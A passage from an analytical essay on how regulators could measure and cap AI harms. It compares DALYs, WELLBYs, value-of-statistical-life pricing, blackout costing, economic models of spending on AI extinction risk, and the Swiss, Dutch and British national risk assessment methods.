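Removing the age weights does not make the unit neutral between young and old. A cap of 1,000 DALYs allows 13 deaths at age 20 but 71 deaths at age 80. Defenders of this difference say older victims lose less and have already had years that the younger ones will never get. Opponents say everyone has an equal claim to protection, however long they have left. Their case seems stronger for AI limits than for hospital budgets, because a hospital can't treat everyone and has to choose, whereas a regulator can stop a company from imposing the risk on either group. The regulator could also keep the DALY limit and add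 a separate cap on deaths.

The unfairness to disabled people is easiest to see in decisions about whom to save. Suppose two people would each live another 40 years, and one has a condition with a disability weight of 0.3. Saving the healthy person gains 40 QALYs, while saving the other gains 28. DALYs give the same result, because saving the person with the condition prevents 40 lost years but adds 40 years of disability, which count as 12 DALYs. A hospital that used either unit alone to set priorities would save the healthy person first.

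Defenders of the weights reply that these measure health, not a person's worth. The Global Burden of Disease weights are meant to capture limits on functioning and exclude any effect on welfare. But a rule that maximises total years of healthy life still gives disabled people lower priority. Some people also dispute whether particular conditions are health losses. The 2021 round includes weights for autism, which many autistic people see as a difference and not an illness.

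A limit on harm can avoid much of this problem, because setting one doesn't require ranking rescues. A regulator can count every death by the victim's age and ignore any earlier illness or disability, which is how the Global Burden of Disease studies already calculate years of life lost.

### Can many small illnesses add up to a death?

A week of mild diarrhoea amounts to about 0.002 DALYs, so about 37,500 such weeks equal the death of one 20-year-old. Some people would find that reasonable, while others would say that no number of such weeks is as bad as a death. This dispute is about whether to add the losses at all, so better surveys of disability weights can't settle it. *Quantifying Harm* (2022), which develops a definition of harm for decisions by AI systems, likewise considers the harm to each person first and treats the total harm to a group as a further question.

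The drinking-water limit of one millionth of a DALY counts deaths and smaller health losses in one total. In WHO's figures for Cryptosporidium, only about one case in a million is fatal. If each death means 70 lost years, deaths account for about 5% of this parasite's burden and diarrhoea for most of the rest, whereas most of the burden that the same limit allows for rotavirus comes from deaths.

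An AI system with hundreds of millions of users could produce a similar result. If 100 million people each lost 0.001 DALYs to poor sleep, the total would be 100,000 DALYs, more than the 72,000 from the attack that killed a thousand 20-year-olds. Analysts could report separately the part of the total that comes from death and severe illness, so that people who reject the sum could set a limit on that part alone.

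### Wellbeing and productivity

The wellbeing-adjusted year (WELLBY) is meant to include harms that don't make people ill. Researchers ask people how satisfied they are with their lives on a scale from 0 to 10, and one WELLBY is a one-point change for one person for one year. Unemployment, loneliness and fear of crime count if they change people's answers.

If AI puts a million people out of work and each reports a life satisfaction score half a point lower for two years, the loss is a million WELLBYs. To compare it with deaths, an analyst has to decide which score is as bad as being dead. If that score is 0, a 20-year-old who would have lived 72 more years at a score of 7 loses 504 WELLBYs, and the job losses equal about 2,000 such deaths. If it is 2, the same death is a loss of 360 WELLBYs, and the job losses equal nearly 2,800.

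Adding WELLBYs also assumes that a rise from 3 to 4 is as large as a rise from 7 to 8, and that different people mean the same thing by a 7. If the answers only rank levels of satisfaction, the totals have the same problem as sums of severity classes. Some serious harms may not affect the answers at all. For example, voters who never learn that someone rigged their election may be as satisfied as before.

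*Productivity and quality-adjusted life years* (2024) discusses a narrower alternative, the productivity-adjusted life year (PALY), which multiplies years lived by an index of productivity. PALYs could count lost work directly, but they leave out quality of life. Unlike QALYs, they would not count the suffering of a retired person with a painful illness.

### Which AI harms does the unit cover?

DALYs work well for pandemics because epidemiologists already estimate deaths by age and the length and severity of illness. They also work for chemical injuries. Someone who lives for 50 years with lung damage at a disability weight of 0.2 loses 10 DALYs, whereas under the British railway weights the same injury would count as 0.025 deaths however long it lasted.

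Mental illness also has disability weights. If conversations with a chatbot caused 10,000 people to have six months of depression at a weight of 0.4, the loss would be 2,000 DALYs. It is harder to find out how many cases the chatbot caused, since some users would have become depressed anyway. Analysts would also have to count suicides separately, because the Global Burden of Disease studies attribute no deaths to any mental disorder except anorexia nervosa, as *The epidemiology and burden of ten mental disorders* explains.

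A DALY total counts job loss only through its effects on health. Suppose a million people lose their jobs and between 1% and 5% of them become depressed for a year, with a disability weight between 0.15 and 0.4. The loss could be between 1,500 and 20,000 DALYs, which leaves out the lost income and status of everyone who stays well. For a blackout, an analyst would have to guess how many people die when hospitals, heating and traffic lights fail, and the total would still omit the disruption to everyone else.

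DALYs measure only lost health, so theft, breaches of privacy and voter suppression add no DALYs unless someone falls ill or dies as a result. The same is true of loss of control, meaning the inability to stop an AI system.

Estimates of AI harm in DALYs or QALYs are hard to find. Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues judged harm by loss of life, financial loss and intangible effects such as loss of privacy, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The closest work on lost health covers air pollution from powering data centres, and it reports the damage in dollars. *Health-Informed Computing* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024) projects that the public health burden of US data centres could exceed $20 billion in 2028, with a burden per household in the worst-affected counties about seven times the national average. The economist Nicholas Muller has put a money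 value on the years of life lost to this pollution (Fortune, 2026). Analysts could restate such results in DALYs if they had the underlying data on deaths by age and cases of illness, but the figures would cover only the pollution from running AI systems, not the harm from their use.

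## How are deaths, injuries and infrastructure failures given a money value?

Counts of deaths or DALYs leave out theft and property damage, which are already measured in money. If analysts also give deaths, injuries and blackouts a money value, they can add all of these harms in dollars. For deaths, they use the value of a statistical life (VSL), which US transport agencies multiply by their injury fractions to value injuries.

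Suppose each of 100,000 people faces a 1-in-100,000 risk of death this year and would pay $100 to remove it. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. The value of a statistical life (VSL) is therefore $100 ÷ 0.00001 = $10 million. Hubbell and Krupnick (2026) stress in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* that the VSL is not the value of a human life. Someone who would pay $100 to avoid the risk would not agree to die for $10 million.

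The latest US value of a statistical life (VSL) is $14.2 million. Injuries are valued as fractions of that amount, at about $43,000 for a minor injury and about $8.4 million for a critical one. Hospital bills and other treatment costs are added to these values, according to the OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis*.

Analysts can also convert the VSL into a value per year of life, which gives an exchange rate between dollars and DALYs. If the average person behind a $10 million VSL has 40 years left, each year is worth $250,000, or about $430,000 if analysts discount future years at 3%. At $430,000 per year and the same discount rate, the death of a 20-year-old with 72 years left is valued at about $12.7 million and the death of an 80-year-old with 14 years left at $4.9 million, while an unadjusted VSL puts both at $10 million. US agencies have to use the same VSL for all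 ages. In 2003 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cut the VSL by 37% for people over 70, and after heavy criticism Congress banned such adjustments, according to the OECD's *Theory and methods of mortality risk valuation*.

### Evidence from wages and surveys

Wage studies measure the extra pay workers accept for dangerous jobs. If two jobs need the same skills, but one carries an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of death each year and pays $1,000 a year more, the extra pay implies a VSL of $10 million. Real jobs differ in other ways, so economists adjust for factors such as education, experience, union membership and location. The result can depend heavily on how they adjust. The OECD describes an Australian study in which different versions of the statistical model gave VSLs from 9.7 million to 34.9 million Australian dollars.

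These studies cover only people of working age, and mostly sudden deaths in accidents. Workers may also misjudge the danger, so their pay may reflect the risk they perceive rather than the actual risk. People who mind danger least are probably more likely to take dangerous jobs, which would make the estimate too low for everyone else. Published estimates can also be too high, if researchers hold back results that look implausibly low. Viscusi and Masterman (2017), in *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, treat this selective publication as a problem for the whole literature.

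Surveys can include retired people and cover any cause of death. An interviewer might describe a city of 10,000 people where a new rule would prevent one death a year, and ask whether the respondent would vote for the rule at a given cost. Researchers vary the cost between respondents and use the share who say yes at each cost to estimate what people would pay. Other surveys ask people to choose between programmes that differ in price, cause of death and how soon the benefit arrives.

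The obvious weakness of these surveys is that respondents don't have to pay the amounts they state. They also struggle with small probabilities. British respondents, for example, offered only about 20% more for a risk reduction three times as large. If people would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death and $120 to remove a 3-in-100,000 risk, the value of a statistical life (VSL) is $10 million based on the first answer and $4 million based on the second.

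Estimates based on house prices are much lower. A US study found that a 67-year-old could move somewhere healthier and cut their yearly risk of death by 0.1 percentage points for less than $3,453 a year. That implies a VSL below $3.5 million.

The US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life (VSL) of $14.2 million took effect on 20 March 2026 and applies to analyses in 2025 dollars. The method dates from 2013, and the figure has risen from $9.1 million for 2012 only because prices and incomes have grown. A limit of $1 billion would have equalled 110 deaths at the 2012 value, but it equals only 70 now. A regulator who sets a limit in dollars therefore has to update it when the VSL changes.

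Experts also disagree about how high the value should be. For 2022 the department used $12.5 million, while the OECD recommends $8.5 million for the United States in 2022 dollars. The OECD figure is based on about 2,400 estimates, so the gap has more to do with the choice of studies than with a shortage of them.

### Why richer countries have higher values

People with more money can pay more for safety, so the value of a statistical life (VSL) rises with income. The OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment* puts it at about $1 million in low- and middle-income countries and $7.1 million across OECD members. The OECD's world average is $2.7 million.

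Few poor countries have studies of their own, so analysts usually scale a value from elsewhere:

VSL in country A = VSL in country B × (income in A ÷ income in B)^E

The exponent E is the income elasticity, which sets how fast the VSL changes with income. *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* (Pega, Momen and colleagues, 2026) uses an elasticity of 1 for a set of World Health Organization estimates. It starts from a US value of $13.4 million, which is 156 times US income per person, so every country's VSL is 156 times its own income per person. A country with a tenth of US income per person therefore has a VSL of $1.34 million. With an elasticity of 1.5, which the OECD suggests testing for poorer countries, its VSL would be about $425,000.

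At the OECD's values, 1,000 deaths from an AI-assisted attack would cost $8.5 billion in the United States and about $1 billion in a typical low- or middle-income country. The attack would therefore breach a cap of $5 billion per event only if it happened in the United States. A company could meet the cap by moving its riskiest deployments to poor countries.

National values make sense when a country pays for its own safety. If a poor country's government spent $14.2 million to prevent each death, it would be taking money that its citizens would rather spend on food or clinics, and clinics might save more lives. That reasoning is much weaker for AI, because the people who profit from a system and the people it endangers may live in different countries. The OECD recommends national values by default but accepts a single value for some policies that affect many countries, such as those on air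 pollution and climate change. A global limit on AI risk fits that exception well.

A single value still has to be chosen. At $2.7 million per death, $1 billion of property damage counts as much as 370 deaths, compared with 70 at $14.2 million. Using the world average would therefore give Americans less protection from AI than they have on their roads. Using the highest national value would avoid this, but it would make the limit stricter everywhere and might keep out some systems that people in poorer countries would want.

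Financial losses raise the same problem of fairness. A $1,000 theft adds the same amount to the total whether the victim is rich and finds it a nuisance or is poor and could lose a year's savings. Pega and colleagues want analysts to show who bears the costs and who gets the benefits alongside any total, and a regulator could require the same for AI.

### The cost of a blackout

Economists price a power cut with the value of lost load, which is the loss to customers for each unit of electricity they don't receive. They can estimate it by asking customers what they would pay to avoid an outage, or by dividing a region's economic output by its electricity use. If a region produces $700 million of goods and services a day with 100,000 megawatt-hours, the second method gives $7,000 per megawatt-hour, many times what customers pay for power.

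A single money value for power cuts doesn't show how much the losses vary. A household may hardly notice a half-hour cut, but after a day its food spoils, and after a week in winter its pipes may have burst. Losses also differ greatly between factories, hospitals and homes.

Analysts can instead set a price for each day a person goes without water, phone or payment services, as Swiss officials do in their national risk assessment. If 2 million people lose tap water for three days and the price is $100 per person-day, the loss is $600 million. A third approach adds up lost output, including losses at firms that still have power but whose suppliers have stopped. It tends to overstate the harm, because factories can make up some of the lost production later.

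The blackout of 14 August 2003 cut power to about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario, after a software fault disabled the alarms at an Ohio utility. The consultancy ICF (2003), in *The Economic Cost of the Blackout*, estimated that customers went without about 920,000 megawatt-hours of electricity. It valued each megawatt-hour at 80 to 120 times the retail price of $93, for a total loss of roughly $7 billion to $10 billion.

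Another consultancy, Anderson Economic Group (2003), added up losses directly in *Northeast Blackout Likely to Reduce US Earnings by $6.4 Billion*. Workers and investors lost $4.2 billion in income, and most of the rest was spoiled goods and costs to utilities. The total is about $150 for each of the more than 40 million Americans affected. That is about $150 per person-day if the average outage lasted one day, or about $75 if it lasted two.

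Neither figure includes the deaths. In *Lights Out*, Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell (2012) compared deaths in New York City during the blackout with the normal number for the season and found about 90 extra deaths, most of them from disease. At $14.2 million each, these come to $1.3 billion. The $6.4 billion economic loss is about $11 billion in 2025 prices, so the deaths add about 12% to it.

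That share is probably too low, because it includes deaths from only one city but economic losses from the whole region. If people had died at the same rate everywhere the power failed, there would have been about 560 deaths, valued at $8 billion. But New York's high-rise buildings may have made the outage more dangerous there, so the true figure could be much lower.

### Counting the same blackout twice

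The two consultancies' estimates measure much the same loss, because the value of the missing electricity includes workers' lost wages. Adding them would give about $15 billion and count much of that loss twice.

Deaths are harder to add to the value of a blackout without double counting. If a survey asks households what they would pay to avoid a blackout, someone whose father depends on an oxygen machine will name a high figure. That figure already includes the danger to the father's life, so adding his expected death at the full value of a statistical life (VSL) counts part of the harm twice. A value based on lost output avoids this problem because it leaves out the danger to life.

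A risk table can contain the same error. Suppose experts value the harm from a blackout at $10 billion, partly because blackouts kill people, and the table then lists 500 expected deaths separately at $14.2 million each. The total is $17.1 billion. If the experts' figure already included $4 billion for deaths, the total should be $13.1 billion.

Analysts can avoid double counting by treating the blackout as a cause and adding up only its consequences: deaths, illness, lost output, damaged property and inconvenience to everyone else. If their only value for the blackout comes from a survey and may already include danger to life, they can report the total with and without the deaths. A regulator who sets separate limits for deaths and for infrastructure failure can count the same blackout against both, since nobody adds the two results together.

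### Prices at catastrophic scale

VSL estimates come from risks of around 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, and the VSL can't stay constant for much larger risks. If the VSL is 156 times yearly income, removing a 1-in-100,000 risk is worth about half a day's income, which almost anyone could pay. Removing a 1-in-1,000 risk is worth eight weeks' income. Removing a 1-in-10 risk would be worth more than 15 years' income, which few people could raise. Someone facing certain death can offer at most everything they own and can borrow, which is usually far less than the VSL.

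The same ceiling applies to humanity as a whole. At the OECD's world average, the deaths of 8 billion people would cost about $22 quadrillion, or roughly two centuries of world output. Nobody could pay that much or be alive to receive it. There may be no answer to how much money people would accept in exchange for extinction.

But the price depends on the size of each person's risk, which can be small even when the event would kill everyone. A 1-in-a-million yearly chance of extinction gives each person a 1-in-a-million yearly chance of dying from it. At $2.7 million per death, removing that risk is worth $2.70 a person, or about $22 billion a year worldwide. People could afford that, so the VSL still gives a usable figure for their own deaths. That figure leaves out the people who would never be born, and anything extra that people would pay to keep their families or civilisation from dying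 with them.

Some writers have argued for a much lower value when the probability is tiny. The US judge Richard Posner used $50,000 per life for the risk that a particle accelerator destroys the planet. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) objects that a life doesn't become less valuable because the threat to it is less likely, and uses a standard $5 million instead. For the 6 billion people then alive, that raises the loss from $300 trillion to $30 quadrillion. The objection wrongly treats the VSL as the value of a life, but Posner's discount is hard to defend anyway. Survey respondents who offer nearly the same sum for any risk reduction imply a higher VSL for smaller risks, the opposite of what Posner assumed.

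### How much to spend on extinction risk from AI

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies the value of a statistical life (VSL) to AI. It starts from a US value of about $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 per person. That is more than annual US output per person, about $85,000, but the payment protects decades of remaining life and people can spread it over many years.

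In the model, one representative person with income y spends x on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, c. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here u(c) is satisfaction from consumption now, δ(x) is the probability of extinction, V is the value of life after the danger has passed, and β discounts it because it lies in the future. Spending more lowers both δ and c. At the best level of spending, one more dollar would cost as much satisfaction now as it would add in expected future life. Jones rearranges this condition as

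s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × v

where s is the share of income spent on safety, η is the percentage fall in risk from 1% more spending, and v is the value of remaining life in years of consumption. A VSL of $10 million is about 180 times yearly US consumption per person. With a risk of 1% and a deliberately low η of 0.01, the right side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 1.8%, so spending should be a little under 2% of income.

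The full calculation replaces that guess for η with assumptions about how much spending reduces the risk. Without any spending, the risk is 1% and arrives after 10 years. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The calculation gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. The table shows how this percentage changes when one assumption changes at a time.

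| Change to the assumptions | Best spending, share of GDP per year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| VSL is $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Future people count as much as one more generation | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The model also accounts for the limit on what people can pay. Jones first tries a shortcut that understates how quickly extra safety spending loses its effect and ignores that each dollar given up hurts more as people get poorer. The shortcut gives a spending level of 40% of GDP, about two and a half times the full model's result.

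Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, drawing the initial risk from between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations, but zero in 33.1%, because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. With the other baseline assumptions unchanged, spending nothing is best at an initial risk of 0.1%.

The weakest assumptions are those about what spending can achieve. Economists have decades of evidence on the VSL, but nobody has measured how much extinction risk spending a year's GDP would remove. Jones varies that figure from 0% to 99% of the removable risk, and the 8.1% average depends on treating every value in that range as equally likely. Jones also uses Covid-19 as motivation, since the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%. This comparison is only suggestive,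 and Jones does not claim that 4% was the right amount.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) compares a future with risky AI to one in which AI is certain to turn out well but people give up part of their consumption every year, forever. Even at the lowest risk estimates the paper takes from AI experts, people should be willing to give up at least 10% of their consumption. This is the value of removing the risk completely, so it doesn't show that any available programme is worth that much.

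Neither result is a risk tolerance criterion. In Jones's baseline, society spends the optimal amount and still faces a 0.67% chance of extinction, because in the model, reducing the risk further would cost more than it is worth. A regulator could reasonably decide that 0.67% is unacceptable and stop the system that causes it. Jones excludes that option by assuming that companies will develop AI regardless.

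### EPA stops pricing some health benefits

Regulators can also decide that a price is too uncertain to use. In January 2026, EPA (2026) announced in its analysis of a rule on gas turbine pollution that it would no longer put a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. The change covers only those two pollutants, though some reports described it as an end to valuing lives. The Department of Transportation raised its own VSL two months later. Still, by EPA's own account, reducing those two pollutants provided most or all of the money benefits of many past air rules.

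EPA's main reason is that its past figures gave the public a "false sense of precision". It often used a national average benefit for each ton of pollution removed, although the real benefit depends on weather, local chemistry and how many people live nearby. It also considers the health effects more uncertain where the air already meets national standards. The agency will keep reporting tons of emissions until it is confident enough in its models to put a money value on their effects.

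Hubbell and Krupnick reply that EPA had reported ranges and tested its assumptions for decades, with repeated outside review. They also say the national standards are a policy choice and don't mark a level below which pollution is harmless. Their best point is that EPA applies its doubts only to benefits. In the turbine analysis, EPA still estimates that the rule will save industry a net $34 million to $87 million over eight years, at a 3% discount rate, and discusses the uncertainty in costs in only a few lines. Hubbell is partly defending past work, having led the EPA team that built the agency's software for estimating benefits, but anyone can check this imbalance in EPA's document.

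EPA is right that a national average per ton can mislead, but local modelling or a wider range would address that better than tons of emissions do. The Salata Institute's *Ignoring Lifesaving When Regulating Air Pollution* points out that emissions alone are almost no guide to health effects, which depend on how much pollution people breathe. Kip Viscusi, who helped develop the government's method for pricing health risks, told Planet Detroit that a zero value for lives saved was "unprecedented". EPA has left the value blank rather than entering zero, but either way the lives saved add nothing to the dollar total.

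An AI regulator could easily make the same mistake, because a company's compliance costs are much easier to estimate than the chance that its model helps someone build a weapon. If the regulator counted only the compliance costs, almost any safeguard would look like a waste of money. Including a wide range for the weapon risk would at least show how large that risk must be for the safeguard to justify its cost.

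The turbine rule is a small case, since EPA expects it to cut nitrogen oxide emissions by 15 to 296 tons in 2032. The stakes are higher for other rules, such as a tighter limit on fine particles, which EPA estimated in 2024 would prevent up to 4,500 early deaths in 2032 and bring net health benefits of up to $46 billion. Outside analysts still make such estimates. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* (2026) estimates about $780 billion in harm from extra air pollution after the repeal of US vehicle and power plant standards.

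## How do national risk assessments combine unlike harms?

Some governments already compare harms as different as deaths, power cuts and lost trust, because they have to decide which disasters to prepare for first. Switzerland converts all of them to francs. Under the Federal Office for Civil Protection's *National Risk Analysis Methodology* (2026), officials and experts estimate 12 kinds of damage from a hazard, price each one and add up the results. The office's *National risk analysis* (2026) applies the method to 44 hazards and ranks pandemics and power shortages as the greatest risks.

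### From 12 kinds of damage to one sum

For each hazard, officials outline a significant, a major and an extreme scenario, but they assess only the major one. For earthquakes, the major scenario has a magnitude of about 6.5 and the extreme one about 7.0. Between six and 25 experts then estimate the damage on 12 indicators. For nine of these, the experts write down their own figures before hearing anyone else's, explain them to the group and try to agree on a value. If they can't agree, the office uses the mean or median.

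Eight of the 12 indicators have a natural unit, such as people, francs or square kilometres. The office prices each unit at roughly what society would spend to prevent one more unit of damage.

| Damage | Unit | Price in francs |
|---|---|---|
| Death | Person | 7.4 million |
| Life-threatening injury or illness | Person | 500,000 |
| Serious injury or illness | Person | 50,000 |
| Minor injury or illness | Person | 1,500 |
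| Need for evacuation, shelter or other care | Person-day | 250 |
| Loss of an essential supply, such as drinking water | Person-day | 500 |
| Disruption of public order and security | Person-day | 500 |
| Damage to an ecosystem | Square kilometre for a year | 330,000 |
| Property damage, response costs and lost output | Franc | 1 |

The office prices a death at Switzerland's value of a statistical life, 7.4 million francs. Of this, 5 million is for the death itself and 2.4 million is for lost work and consumer spending. It prices a life-threatening casualty at a tenth of the 5 million, or 500,000 francs. It weights the two less severe kinds of casualty at 0.1 and 0.003 of a life-threatening one, which prices them at 50,000 and 1,500 francs.

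Under the Swiss prices, a serious casualty, meaning someone who needs inpatient care, counts as about 0.007 of a death. European railways count a serious injury as 0.1 of a death, about 15 times as much. A limit based on the Swiss prices would therefore be much more lenient towards an AI-assisted attack that injured many people and killed few than one based on the railway weight.

The office also weights lost supplies by type. Drinking water and food count in full, electricity at a tenth and news media at a hundredth. A day without news media is valued at 5 francs per person, so if 9 million people lost all access for a week, the harm would come to 315 million francs, about the same as 43 deaths. The office admits that the supply weights have no scientific basis and says it developed them while using the method.

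### A price for public confidence

The other four indicators have no natural unit. They cover violations of Swiss territory, damage to cultural heritage, damage to the country's reputation and loss of public confidence in government. For each indicator, experts match the scenario to one of up to eight described severity classes, and the office gives that class the same monetary value as the matching class of property damage.

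Class A5 for property damage runs from 1.5 billion to 5 billion francs, and the office uses the geometric mean, about 2.7 billion. Although nobody has asked the Swiss what they would pay to prevent a class A5 loss of confidence, such a loss therefore adds the same amount to the total.

The classes for deaths use the same steps. Class A5 covers 300 to 1,000 deaths, with a mean of about 550. At 5 million francs per death, that mean comes to 2.75 billion francs. By placing the two harms in the same class, the office treats several weeks of damaged confidence as equal to about 550 deaths. The table shows this implied equivalence for every class.

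| Class | Loss of confidence | Signs that the office lists | Value in francs | Deaths in the same class (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | A few days, over issues of medium importance | Highly critical reporting, negative posts | 27 million | 5.5 |
| A2 | One to a few weeks, over issues of medium importance | Isolated demonstrations | 87 million | 17 |
| A3 | One to a few weeks, over significant issues | Extremely critical reporting, isolated demonstrations | 270 million | 55 |
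| A4 | A few to several weeks, over significant issues | Fake news, large demonstrations | 870 million | 170 |
| A5 | Several weeks, over significant issues | Isolated mass demonstrations, even strikes | 2.7 billion | 550 |
| A6 | Several weeks, with considerable damage to general confidence | Nationwide mass demonstrations, prolonged strikes in many sectors | 8.7 billion | 1,700 |
| A7 | Several months, with significant damage to general confidence | More fake news, general strikes | 27 billion | 5,500 |
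| A8 | Lasting, severe or even irreversible | Local groups that run public life themselves, even vigilantes | 87 billion | 17,000 |

The rate differs in the final sum because each death there adds the full 7.4 million francs, so a class A5 loss of confidence equals about 370 deaths. The office kept the class boundaries fixed when it raised the value assigned to a death from 6.2 million francs. As a result, a loss of confidence now counts for less relative to deaths, apparently without a deliberate decision.

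Neighbouring classes can be hard to tell apart. A4 and A5 differ mainly in whether demonstrations are "large" or "mass" and whether people go on strike, but the difference is worth about 250 deaths at the full price. Suppose a cyberattack cuts off drinking water for a million people for three days, at a cost of 1.5 billion francs. It also kills 20 people (148 million) and causes 40 life-threatening, 300 serious and 2,000 minor casualties (38 million). Property damage and lost output add 800 million, bringing the total to about 2.5 billion francs. Including the loss of confidence raises the total to 3.4 billion if the experts choose A4, 5.2 billion if they choose A5 and 11.2 billion if they choose A6.

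The office holds workshops at the end of the process to check ratings across hazards, and the workshops can change a rating by at most one unit. This limit prevents large, poorly supported changes, but a move of one class still changes the value of lost confidence by a factor of about three.

The scale also has a ceiling, so even an irreversible loss of confidence can add at most 87 billion francs. By contrast, experts can enter a specific number of deaths, so a pandemic that killed 100,000 people would add 740 billion. The scale for territory starts at A4, so even a brief deliberate operation by foreign security forces on Swiss soil counts as much as about 120 deaths.

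### Sum, weighted sum or highest class

An aggregation rule turns scores for several kinds of harm into one score. The simplest is a sum, which requires scores in the same unit and no double counting. A sum also assumes that how bad one harm is doesn't depend on which other harms occur. That may be false in a disaster, since losing power is worse when the hospitals are full.

A weighted sum multiplies each score by a weight before adding. When the scores are amounts of harm, such as deaths or person-days, the weights are exchange rates, as the Swiss prices are. When the scores are class numbers, weighting them doesn't correct for unequal steps between classes. In both kinds of sum, less of one harm can make up for more of another, so a scenario with more deaths may rank as less severe because it destroys less property.

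Another rule gives an event the class of its worst harm. This avoids adding deaths to francs, but each class still has to be equally severe for every kind of harm, because the rule treats the top class for deaths and the top class for money as equally bad. The rule also ignores how many kinds of harm an event causes.

The choice of rule for combining harms can reverse a ranking. Suppose one AI incident reaches class A5 on a single Swiss indicator, and a second reaches A4 on five, including reputation and public confidence. If only the highest class counts, the first is worse. If the harms are added up in francs, the second is worse, at about 4.35 billion to 2.7 billion. But if the regulator gives reputation and confidence zero weight because their prices seem arbitrary, the second incident's total falls to 2.61 billion and the first is worse again.

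The Swiss office publishes each scenario's damage class on each of the 12 indicators alongside the total. A reader who rejects the price assigned to confidence can therefore look at deaths and property damage separately.

### How the Dutch score damage to democracy

The Dutch method has a criterion for democratic institutions themselves, which the Swiss list lacks. Its scoring guide, *Leidraad risicobeoordeling Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid* (2022), comes from ANV, a network of Dutch research institutes and intelligence services. The Dutch government says in its international security strategy for 2026 to 2030 that the risk analysis based on this guide remains part of its overall framework.

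Analysts score each scenario on up to 18 criteria, using classes from A (limited) to E (catastrophic). The class boundaries are 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 for deaths, and €50 million, €500 million, €5 billion and €50 billion for costs. If a letter means the same severity on every criterion, one death is equivalent to €5 million in costs. But serious injuries and chronic illnesses have the same boundaries as deaths, so one serious injury or chronic illness would count as much as one death. That would be hard to defend, which suggests that analysts should not treat the letters as interchangeable across criteria.

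Analysts rate damage to democracy as none, limited or considerable in each of five areas: political representation, public administration, the police and security system, independent courts, and constitutional rights and freedoms. The damage must be structural, so a single incident doesn't count. ANV's examples of considerable damage include citizens abandoning elections en masse and parliament approving a loss of rights.

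The class depends on how many of the five areas are damaged and how badly. Limited damage to one or two areas gives an A, and limited damage to all five gives a C. If at least half of the damaged areas have considerable damage, the class is C for one or two damaged areas, D for three or four, and E for five. The class rises by one if limited damage lasts more than six months in every affected area, and considerable damage to four areas raises it to E.

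Suppose a ruling party uses AI to identify opposition voters and parliament passes a law that takes away their right to vote. That is considerable damage to both rights and political representation, so it falls in class C, the same class as 100 to 1,000 deaths. It would still be class C if the law were permanent, because the adjustment for duration applies only to limited damage. If the government also put limited pressure on the courts, the class would rise to D. The score therefore depends more on how many institutions are damaged than on how badly any one of them is damaged.

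Still, the Dutch criterion covers harms that the Swiss one could miss. ANV includes covert influence and undermining whose effects appear only later, whereas the signs listed in the Swiss classes are mostly public reactions. For example, secret manipulation of judges could receive a Dutch score before anyone protested.

ANV combines harms within a criterion in several ways. It adds up property damage, health costs, financial losses and response costs in euros. For the environment, analysts score damage to protected nature areas and general environmental damage separately and use the higher class. They score democracy with a separate table. The guide has no chapter on merging the 18 criteria into one score, so its classes for deaths, costs and democracy can be shown side by side without agreement on how to weigh them against each other.

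### Britain's single score

Britain scores seven dimensions of harm from 0 to 5 and combines them into one overall impact score. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) lists the dimensions as human welfare, public behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations, with no separate score for democracy. The public text doesn't give the formula for combining the scores, but the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) says the most severe consequences drive the overall score, which is closer to the highest-class rule than to a plain sum.

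Britain's 2026 register, published in July, adds interference in democracy as a possible cause of harm, but experts have to score its effects on the same seven dimensions. An internal method document released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) lists public perception and public outrage as the indicators of behavioural harm. A rigged election could score highly on these indicators if it caused an uproar, but might score very low if nobody noticed the fraud. Under the document's rules, risks that scored 0 in several categories were unlikely to enter the assessment, which could exclude a harm that was severe but confined to politics.

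Some of Britain's scores also lose information through averaging. In 2023 the Cabinet Office grouped its most sensitive risks to protect secret information, and plotted each group at its average impact and likelihood scores. ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security compared to that of chemical weapons* reports that this put cyberattacks as a group at moderate impact. Like any average of class numbers, that score can hide the worst attack in the group.

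The UK government assesses AI as a whole using a separate method for chronic risks, which are long-term problems that gradually erode the economy, security or way of life. Officials must still consider how AI could worsen sudden events, such as cyberattacks. This split makes sense for emergency planning, but it means the register has no single score for the total harm from AI.

### Outside reviews and the missing probabilities

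Vlek (2013), in *How Solid Is the Dutch (and the British) National Risk Assessment?*, used decision theory to examine both countries' methods, mainly the Dutch one, including how analysts developed scenarios and assessed their impact. Pruyt, Wijnmalen and Bökkerink (2013), in *What can we learn from the evaluation of the dutch national risk assessment?*, responded in the same journal two months later.

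Both countries later changed their assessments. The Dutch network stopped producing annual assessments after 2014 and introduced new formats in 2016 and 2019, according to ANV's *Dutch National Risk Assessment 2022* (2023). In Britain, the Cabinet Office commissioned the Royal Academy of Engineering's *National Security Risk Assessment Methodology Review*, which examined the 2019 method. The next British assessment extended the period over which it assessed accidents and natural hazards from two years to five. The timing alone doesn't show that Vlek's critique prompted any of these changes.

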